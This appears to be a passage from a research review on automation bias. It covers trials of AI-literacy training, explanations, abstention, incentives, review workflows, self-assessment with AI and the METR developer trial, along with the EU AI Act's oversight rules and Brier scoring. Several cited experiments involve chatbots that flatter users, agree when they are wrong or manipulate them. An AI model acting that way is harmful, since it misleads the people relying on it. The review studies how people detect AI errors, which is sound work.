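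Longer courses don't guarantee protection either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received suggestions without errors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial had no group of untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm from the errors, but it clearly didn't eliminate it.

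Training may even make matters worse if it teaches the wrong thing. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability. About 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had also received some training in using it. Blanchard and colleagues describe this as training in prompt engineering, or writing instructions that get good results from a model. People who have just learned to write better instructions may expect better answers and check them less, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether this happened.

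### Practice on real errors

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils in grades 8 and 9 a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why they make errors. The pupils then practised in small groups. They received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a further question.

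Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good ones (74.4% compared with 79.2%). After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. The workshop group's final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

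Unlike the Estonian lesson, the workshop made pupils more critical of poor material without making them much more critical of good material. It's uncertain whether they became better at telling the two apart. Their d-prime, which measures this ability, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. School timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The main task was to notice that a prompt lacked information, which is related to catching a false statement in a fluent answer but may be easier.

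In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people look for an AI system's faults directly. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a text classifier (not a chatbot) that was right eight times out of ten and highlighted the words behind its verdict. All four groups judged two sets of ten reviews. Between the sets, three of the groups debugged the system on eight other reviews. They corrected the highlights, said whether the verdict was right, and then learned what they had missed.

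Afterwards, these participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. They were no better at keeping correct first answers when the AI gave bad advice, which they did 61% of the time, compared with 64% before.

The researchers suspect that early exposure to the system's weaknesses put people off, and the choice of examples probably contributed. The classifier was wrong on half the reviews in the debugging exercise but only a fifth of the others, so the exercise exaggerated how often it failed. Participants had already guessed that it was right only about six times in ten, so they needed to hear that it was more accurate than they thought. However, it is uncertain whether the exercise did any harm, because the changes from the first set to the second did not differ reliably from those in the group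 that skipped it. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study and may simply have become tired.

An earlier experiment combined lessons about the AI's mistakes with feedback on people's own mistakes. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems and an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. Half of them did a four-problem tutorial that showed them the correct answer and, if they had chosen wrongly, explained why they were wrong. The tutorial had no reliable effect overall. People who had overrated their own performance seemed to rely on the AI more sensibly afterwards, while accuracy among those who had underrated themselves dropped from 73% to 55%.

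Some of that drop would probably have happened without the tutorial. People who underrated themselves in the first round had tended to score unusually well, and an unusually good score on six questions is hard to repeat. The tutorial may have misled some of them into thinking they were better than the AI, as the researchers suggest, but showing that would require comparing them with similar people who skipped it.

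| Training | Length | What people practised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on ChatGPT, Estonian pupils | 4 minutes | Nothing | More right answers rejected, no reliable change in wrong answers accepted |
| Morrill and Noetel's text | 5 minutes | Nothing | Less overreliance and less underreliance |
| Tutorial on logic problems | 4 problems | Solving problems with feedback | No reliable change overall |
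| Debugging a classifier | 8 reviews | Finding errors with feedback | Lower accuracy afterwards, but no reliable difference from the untrained group |
| Workshop, French pupils | 2 hours | Judging answers and revising prompts | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |

The workshop probably succeeded in part because it taught pupils what to do with a doubtful answer. They had rehearsed rewriting the prompt and asking another question, while the people judging hotel reviews could only follow the AI or trust their own judgment, which was worse than the AI's. Content probably matters as well, since Chiang and Yin's text and Cabrera's descriptions both told people where the system was likely to fail. Length doesn't explain the results, since two texts of nearly the same length had different effects. Practice alone doesn't explain them either, because people also practised in the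 tutorial and the debugging exercise. No experiment has varied content, length and practice separately, so these explanations are guesses based on a handful of very different studies.

### Why opinions change more easily than behaviour

The banners in the flattery experiment slightly changed people's opinions of the chatbot but had no clear effect on how it influenced them. Blanchard and colleagues cite a similar result from Spearing and colleagues, who found that interventions about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

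How researchers measure opinions may be part of the explanation. A banner saying the chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong practically supplies the answer to a later question about how objective it was. Lowering a rating by a point is much easier than changing your mind about a quarrel with a friend.

It can also be sensible to keep following an AI system after losing some confidence in it. Suppose a reviewer gets 60% of questions right alone and believes the AI gets 90% right, until a warning persuades her that the true figure is 75%. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, she should still accept all of them. If the warning pushed her estimate below 60%, she should reject all of them, which still wouldn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. To do that, she needs information about individual answers, which a general belief about AI doesn't provide.

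Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations for their result. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users but assume that they would see through it themselves. Finally, they suggest that labels give people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more. They cite two papers for this, but one of them, the Estonian experiment, gives little support because pupils who read the lesson relied on ChatGPT less.

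People's behaviour can also change when their opinions don't. The French workshop barely changed pupils' stated attitudes to AI, and neither those attitudes nor their self-rated awareness of their own thinking predicted how they behaved with the chatbot. People who debugged the classifier became less willing to switch to its answers, though their trust in it and their estimates of its accuracy hardly changed. So an organisation that evaluates training with a questionnaire about trust or confidence may learn very little about whether the training worked.

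### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and education. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. The design must also let them understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system.

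These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

The awareness provision is the easiest of these to satisfy formally. A supplier could display a banner or add a page on automation bias to the manual, but the evidence gives little reason to expect either to stop an overseer from accepting a wrong answer. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training presumably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, yet its errors still lowered their scores. However, none of these experiments followed professional overseers through months of work with one system, who might learn its weaknesses in ways that no short experiment can capture.

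The requirement to understand the system's limits is more promising, provided that the supplier specifies the kinds of case in which the system fails rather than just admitting that it can fail. The right to disregard the output also matters more when overseers have a better option for a doubtful case, such as ordering another test or passing it to a specialist. Before relying on any training to meet Article 14, a supplier or employer could test trained overseers and untrained colleagues on a mixture of right and wrong outputs and compare the two groups' overreliance and underreliance.

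## Explanations, incentives and the effort of checking

A reviewer who knows that an AI system makes mistakes may still accept its answers without checking them, because checking takes effort and most of the answers are right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance often comes from this kind of choice. If they are right, an organisation can reduce overreliance by making checks easier or more rewarding.

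### The cost-benefit account

Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, do the task alone, or check the answer with whatever help the AI provides. Accepting takes no effort but means accepting any mistakes the AI has made, while working alone can take a lot of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people weigh the effort of each option against its likely benefit, often without noticing, and choose whichever seems most worthwhile. For example, few people send their boss an automatically suggested reply on an important matter without reading it first, because a short reply is easy to read and a bad one could embarrass them.

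On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier, and many explanations don't. When an AI answers a question about a passage and adds a justification, reading the justification can take as much effort as reading the passage. When an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists the ingredients, the user still has to estimate the calories in each one and add them up.

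This helps explain some disappointing earlier results. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The people and the AI were about equally accurate, so there was no good reason to defer to the AI in general. If the explanations took as much effort to check as the questions took to answer, they gave people no new reason to check. That would explain the lack of improvement but not the rise in acceptance, since an explanation that nobody uses should leave acceptance unchanged. People may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, much as they do with fluent prose.

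Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no reliable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can follow a highlighted path through it, so the highlighting saves them little time.

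The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI listed its route in words ("left, left, up"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation, presumably because tracing the directions square by square was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. They accepted none when the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw the blue version, and each was shown about three wrong answers, but the result suggests that people will reject an error they can see at a glance.

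Another experiment paid 114 people one cent for each correct answer on the hardest mazes in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher, but the highlighted path, which made answers easier to check, had a much larger effect. If the published coefficients are log odds, as their size suggests, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer to about a twelfth, and the higher pay cut them to about two-fifths.

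An error in the maze explanations always showed up as a line through a wall. Most explanations don't make errors this visible. For example, a reader who closely follows a language model's argument from an invented legal precedent may find nothing wrong. The maze results therefore support explanations that expose errors, such as a calculation set out line by line, more than they support explanations in general.

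The account is also hard to refute. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting would help in the medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. Without some way to measure effort in advance, researchers can attribute almost any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues took a step towards such a measure by working out how much money an explanation was worth to participants. Participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

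### Sources, stated uncertainty and abstention

A reference to a source may be as easy to check as the highlighted path or as hard as the written directions. A link that opens at the supporting sentence lets a reader check a claim in seconds, while a reader given only the title of a 60-page report still has to find the relevant passage. This is an inference from the maze tasks, which involved no documents. References may also persuade people who never follow them.

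The lawyers who cited nonexistent cases are hard to explain with the cost-benefit account. Searching for a case in a legal database is quick, and citing a false one can damage a lawyer's career, so checking would have taken little effort and brought a large benefit. The account fits them only because people weigh the benefit they expect, and someone who doesn't suspect an error expects no benefit from checking, however easy it is.

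An AI system can give people a reason to check its answer by admitting doubt. Saying "I'm not sure, but..." tells people that a check is more likely to find an error, though it doesn't make the answer easier to check. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which uncertainty expressed in the first person reduced overreliance when people were looking up information. The benefit depends on the system expressing doubt about the answers it gets wrong. If it hedges every answer, it gives people no more guidance than a general warning, and if it hedges its correct answers instead, it leads people to check in the wrong places.

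A system can also abstain from answering when it would probably be wrong. The reviewer then has no wrong answer to accept and one fewer suggestion to check, but must do that part of the work alone. Developers have mostly trained systems to answer everything. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that researchers have studied when a system should abstain far more than how people react when it does.

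In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or openly abstained on some. Abstention made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more willing to accept the advice they received, but tended to make those who considered themselves less knowledgeable accept less of it. The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort. In their explanation, confident people repeatedly have to reconcile the advice with their own opinion, so abstention gives them a break from that effort, while less confident people lose help they wanted. When the AI advised on every decision, the confident group also accepted less of its advice as the session went on, and abstention slowed this decline.

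The experiment measured whether people accept advice, not whether they catch errors. All the advice was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement, and exploratory results suggest that the confident group's decisions became more accurate. If a system is sometimes wrong, the same willingness to accept advice could increase overreliance. The AI also abstained at random. A real system would abstain on questions that are difficult for it, so people might check its other answers less.

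### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Reviewers often decide whether to consult an AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people this choice in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A GPT-4o chatbot was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

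In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, a gain of 25 points and a loss of about 14 (the abstract gives 15). People with the chatbot opened it on only about half the puzzles, so the effect on those who used it must have been larger. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% in the group without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

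Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, but this figure exaggerates its influence. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and many of those who followed the chatbot to the tempting answer would have given it anyway. Participants who consulted the chatbot also followed its correct answers more often (92.7%), so they were still using some judgment. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the study randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

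In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. A deadline makes careful thought harder, so under the cost-benefit account they should have relied more on the chatbot. Accuracy fell, but people consulted the chatbot slightly less often with the deadline (49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% without it) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Consulting a chatbot also takes time, which may have offset any temptation to rely on it.

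The third experiment tested whether people would do better if they were rewarded. About half of its 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
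| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Puzzles correct, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles correct, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles correct, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. With the bonus and feedback, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them, and accepted more of its right ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved, with d-prime rising from about 0.3 to about 1.2 in a rough calculation from these averages. General warnings and short lessons rarely improve this ability.

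The last row of the table, however, suggests that people became better at the puzzles in general, perhaps because the feedback taught them that the obvious answer was usually wrong. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points on the one puzzle that people had to solve without a chatbot, compared with 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points in ordinary conditions and by about 19 with the bonus and feedback. Chance could explain the difference between these losses, but there is no sign that the harm became smaller.

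The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback probably contributed a good deal, since it also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, which they would not have learned from a bonus alone.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People can work out the answers to puzzles like these. When they can't work out an answer, it may be sensible to admit it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when an AI is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong.

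In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" or the equivalent on 36% of questions without AI and 6% with it. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. This time the share fell from 44% to 3%. In the later experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. The third of these also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of letting people ask for it.

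| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", Study 3 (reminder of stakes at every question) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", Study 4 (AI answer always shown) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

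Stakes helped people with AI answer more questions correctly, partly because they asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, versus 5.3 without stakes). But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI, and answered fewer questions correctly.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI here can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Somebody who saw a film once, years ago, has good reason to expect a chatbot to answer questions about it more accurately than they can, and several newer models often did answer most of these questions correctly. People should say "I don't know" less often when a source they have reason to trust gives them an answer. The experiments show how much harm such a source can do when it is wrong, but nobody has repeated them with an AI that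 is usually right.

One result supports a stronger criticism, that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Without stakes, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. Some of the people with AI must have given up correct answers that they already knew or could have guessed.

The payment rule may explain why stakes didn't bring back "I don't know" answers. With ten cents to win or lose, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks their answer is more likely right than wrong. In Study 2, participants with AI and stakes rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. That estimate was wrong, and a reward for accuracy doesn't correct it. In Study 3, the averages imply that people with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions under this rule, while those without it would have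 lost about three cents. Losing that much might have changed the minds of those with AI about its reliability if they had learned of each loss as it happened.

### When flagging an error means more work

At work, rejecting an AI's answer often creates more work, such as writing the correct answer or justifying the rejection. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right number whenever they marked one incorrect.

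Participants who had to supply a correction flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. Beck and colleagues report this result in their abstract, but they also found that these participants wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Overall, these participants judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for participants who didn't have to supply a number. This small advantage disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to flag anything, but didn't make their judgments less accurate overall. It shifted their threshold for flagging in the opposite direction from the warning in the invented example at the start.

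Such a shift may still be harmful. If nobody flags a wrong emissions figure, it goes into the database, but a correct figure flagged by mistake can be checked again. Where missed errors do more damage than false alarms, a rule that discourages flagging makes the process worse even if total accuracy stays the same.

The experiment also suggests that people who are sceptical of AI make better reviewers. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

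However, the mix of right and wrong figures gave suspicious participants an advantage. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, and four of the seven figures were wrong. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, those scores would be 5% and 95%, and a general tendency to reject would lower a reviewer's score. The result is a reason to ask reviewers what they think of AI, but it gives little support for hiring only people who dislike it.

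The other two variations made no clear difference. Some participants saw three correct figures at the start and others saw three wrong ones, but both groups judged the remaining seven about equally well. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%, and the offer had no meaningful effect either.

Lack of knowledge seems to have limited performance more than lack of effort did. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Participants could not have acquired that knowledge in the few minutes the task allowed,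 whatever bonus they were offered.

### Why incentives work in some experiments and not in others

| Experiment | Task | Reward | Feedback | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Large mazes | 50 cents per correct answer instead of one cent | During practice only | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer | After every answer | Wrong answers rejected 42% of the time instead of 20% |
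| Marcoccia and colleagues | Details of films | Ten cents won or lost per answer | None reported | More correct answers, but few more "I don't know" responses |
| Beck and colleagues | Emissions tables | £0.75 for the top 10% | None reported after the tutorial | No meaningful effect |

The type of payment explains part of the pattern. In the three experiments where rewards had some effect, every correct answer earned money. Beck and colleagues instead offered a prize that only one person in ten would win. For a participant with average chances, the prize had an expected value of 7.5 pence, on top of £1.95 for taking part. People who doubted their ability had even less reason to try for it.

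The size of the reward explains less. Participants in the film experiments could gain or lose 60 cents in total, which is a lot compared with their basic pay of 30 pence. Yet the stakes changed their behaviour less than the bonus and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where seven correct answers earned $1.40 plus the lottery entries.

The task probably matters more. Rewarding effort helps when people can find the error by working harder, such as a wall that a path crosses or the flaw in a puzzle's tempting answer. Extra effort can't make them remember a turtle's colour or teach them accounting rules. In the film experiments, the reward could mainly change whether people asked the AI and whether they believed it. They asked less often and got somewhat more answers right.

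Feedback is the other likely reason. People in the puzzle experiment found out when the chatbot had misled them and could adjust, while those in the film experiments could lose money on every question and remain confident. This explanation is only plausible, because the four studies compared are very different and no experiment has varied the task, the payment and the feedback separately. The comparison still suggests that an organisation considering bonuses for reviewers should first find out whether they can detect the errors and whether they learn which ones they missed.

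### Making errors easy to flag

These results suggest that a review process should make flagging an error no more work than accepting the output. Many processes don't do this. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 outputs a day, 20 of which are wrong, and has to spend four minutes writing a correction for each one she flags. Catching every error would add 80 minutes to her day, while missing them all would add nothing. If her manager also counts how many outputs she gets through, she will look more productive when she is careless.

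If the drop in corrections is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group decide whether each suggestion is right and another correct those that the first group flags. A reviewer can then raise a doubt with one click. The main drawback of easy flagging is that people flag more correct answers, as participants in the emissions task did when they could flag a figure without correcting it. The second group provides some protection against this, because false alarms that someone else examines waste time but don't introduce errors.

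When one person has to both find and correct errors, an organisation can let her flag outputs as she goes and correct them later, in time set aside for corrections. It can also exclude flagged outputs from her daily target or count each one as several. These arrangements remove the penalty for finding an error, but none of the experiments tested them.

Another way to even out the work is to make accepting take more effort. For example, a reviewer could have to click on the source cell in the table before approving an emissions figure. This forced pause has the usual drawbacks, but unlike a delay or a tick box, it makes the reviewer do part of the check. It would also have worked well for catching figures from the wrong year, though not errors that required knowledge of the rules.

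A convenient button for flagging errors won't help people who don't notice them. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with the manipulative chatbot, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Even the warnings that reduced the chatbot's influence didn't lead people to flag more messages. A manager who sees few flags therefore can't tell whether the outputs are good, reviewers are missing errors, or reviewers are working around errors without reporting them.

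The same imbalance can affect people who judge whole systems. An evaluator who must write a ten-page justification to fail a product, but only sign a form to pass it, has a reason to pass it. The size of this effect is unknown, but an organisation can easily avoid the problem by requiring the same report for either verdict.

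## Predicting, keeping score and arguing against one's own view

In Shaw and Nave's last experiment, people who received a bonus learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. People who use AI at work rarely find out so quickly, and many never do. They have to rely on their own sense of how well things are going, which is often badly wrong.

### How well people judge their own work with AI

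In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with GPT-4o in a window beside each one. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. In a second experiment, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates and added a group who worked without AI.

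| | Participants | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI clearly improved people's scores, though they still did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 13.65. It's less clear that AI made them overestimate themselves more. Koch's review of research on AI and self-assessment, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), describes the gap between actual and estimated scores as widening with AI. The first experiment suggested this, but it compared its participants with those of an earlier study instead of a control group. In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much.

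An overestimate of the same size may still matter more with AI, because someone who thinks hardly any errors are left has little reason to look for them. In the second experiment, people without AI thought they had made about 6.4 mistakes but had made 10.3. People with AI thought they had made 2.9 but had made 6.7, so they were unaware of more than half of their mistakes.

People's confidence in individual answers was also a weak guide to which ones were correct. With AI, they were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one about 62% of the time, compared with 61% without AI and 50% by chance.

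Part of the problem may be that people overrated the chatbot. After the first experiment, they guessed that it would have solved nearly 18 of the problems on its own, about four too many. Someone who mostly copies answers from a source they think is right 90% of the time will expect to score about 18. Participants who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their own scores slightly more.

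Another possible cause is that the work feels easy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves. People may also pick up confidence from the AI. Koch cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone.

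### METR's trial with software developers

Experienced professionals can also misjudge what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

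Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers had timed the tasks themselves, so their records contradicted their impression. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But each developer completed only about 15 tasks, and these varied too much in length for anyone to spot a 19% difference by eye. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing output. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although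 Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

The slowdown doesn't apply to programming in general, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to contribute, and the projects had strict quality standards. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do a set task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

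It is also out of date. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February on a trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both margins of error include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. METR thinks that developers had become faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

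The follow-up therefore changes the answer on whether AI slows experienced developers down, but it provides no new estimate of how far they misjudge their own speed. The first trial is still good evidence that people can sincerely report saving time when they actually lost it. An evaluator who asks a pilot group whether a tool saved them time should also have the group do timed tasks.

### Writing a prediction before the test

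Once the results of a test are in, it is easy to decide that they are roughly what one expected. An evaluator can prevent this by writing down a prediction first:

1. Restate the claim so that a test could prove it wrong. "Our assistant handles most customer queries" might become "of 200 queries picked at random from last month, the assistant will answer at least 140 well enough for a senior agent to send the reply unchanged".
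2. Write down the probability that the claim will pass.
3. Write down which results would change your mind, in both directions. Fewer than 100 good replies might end the trial, and more than 170 might justify a wider rollout than planned.
4. Date the note, give it to a colleague, and run the test.

The third step matters most for people who already hold a strong view. If an enthusiast or a sceptic can't name a result that would change their mind, the test is a waste of money.

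No experiment seems to have tested whether this practice improves judgments of whole AI systems. The closest experiments, in which people answered a question before seeing the AI's answer, had mixed results. Predicting also isn't enough by itself. The developers in METR's study forecast how long every task would take with and without AI, recorded how long it actually took, and were still wrong about the overall effect.

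The outcome also has to be something that other people can measure. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 2 times as of March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their new answers with their forecasts. This would show whether they are consistent, but their forecasts could look accurate even if they overrate AI in both years.

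### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score is the usual way to score predictions given as probabilities. Each outcome counts as 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed. Your score is the average squared difference between the outcomes and the probabilities you gave, so lower is better.

Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten vendor claims a 90% chance of holding, and six hold. Each success adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the four failures adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, which divided by ten claims gives a score of 0.33. If a colleague said 60% every time, each success would add 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

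| Evaluator | Forecasts for the ten claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% for all | 0.33 |
| Sceptic | 20% for all | 0.40 |
| Undecided | 50% for all | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 60% for all | 0.24 |
| Discriminating | 80% for six claims, of which five hold; 30% for four, of which one holds | 0.16 |

The enthusiast would have done better by saying 50% every time. The calibrated evaluator's stated probability matches how often claims hold, but she can't tell good claims from bad ones, so she barely beats the undecided colleague. Only the last evaluator can tell them apart, so her score is much lower.

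The score also rewards honesty. If a claim really has probability p of holding and you say f, your expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Your forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so exaggerating in either direction makes your expected score worse. If p is the share of claims that held up, the same formula splits the enthusiast's score of 0.33 into 0.09 for overconfidence and 0.24 for the uncertainty that remains when someone gives every claim the same probability.

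Ten claims are enough to expose gross overconfidence. If each claim had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only about a 1% chance that six or fewer would hold. Small errors take many more claims to detect. If 60% of claims hold in the long run, it would take nearly 400 claims to show reliably that a forecaster who always says 60% is better than one who always says 70%. Most evaluators will never judge that many, so they should use the score to find large errors and ignore small differences between colleagues.

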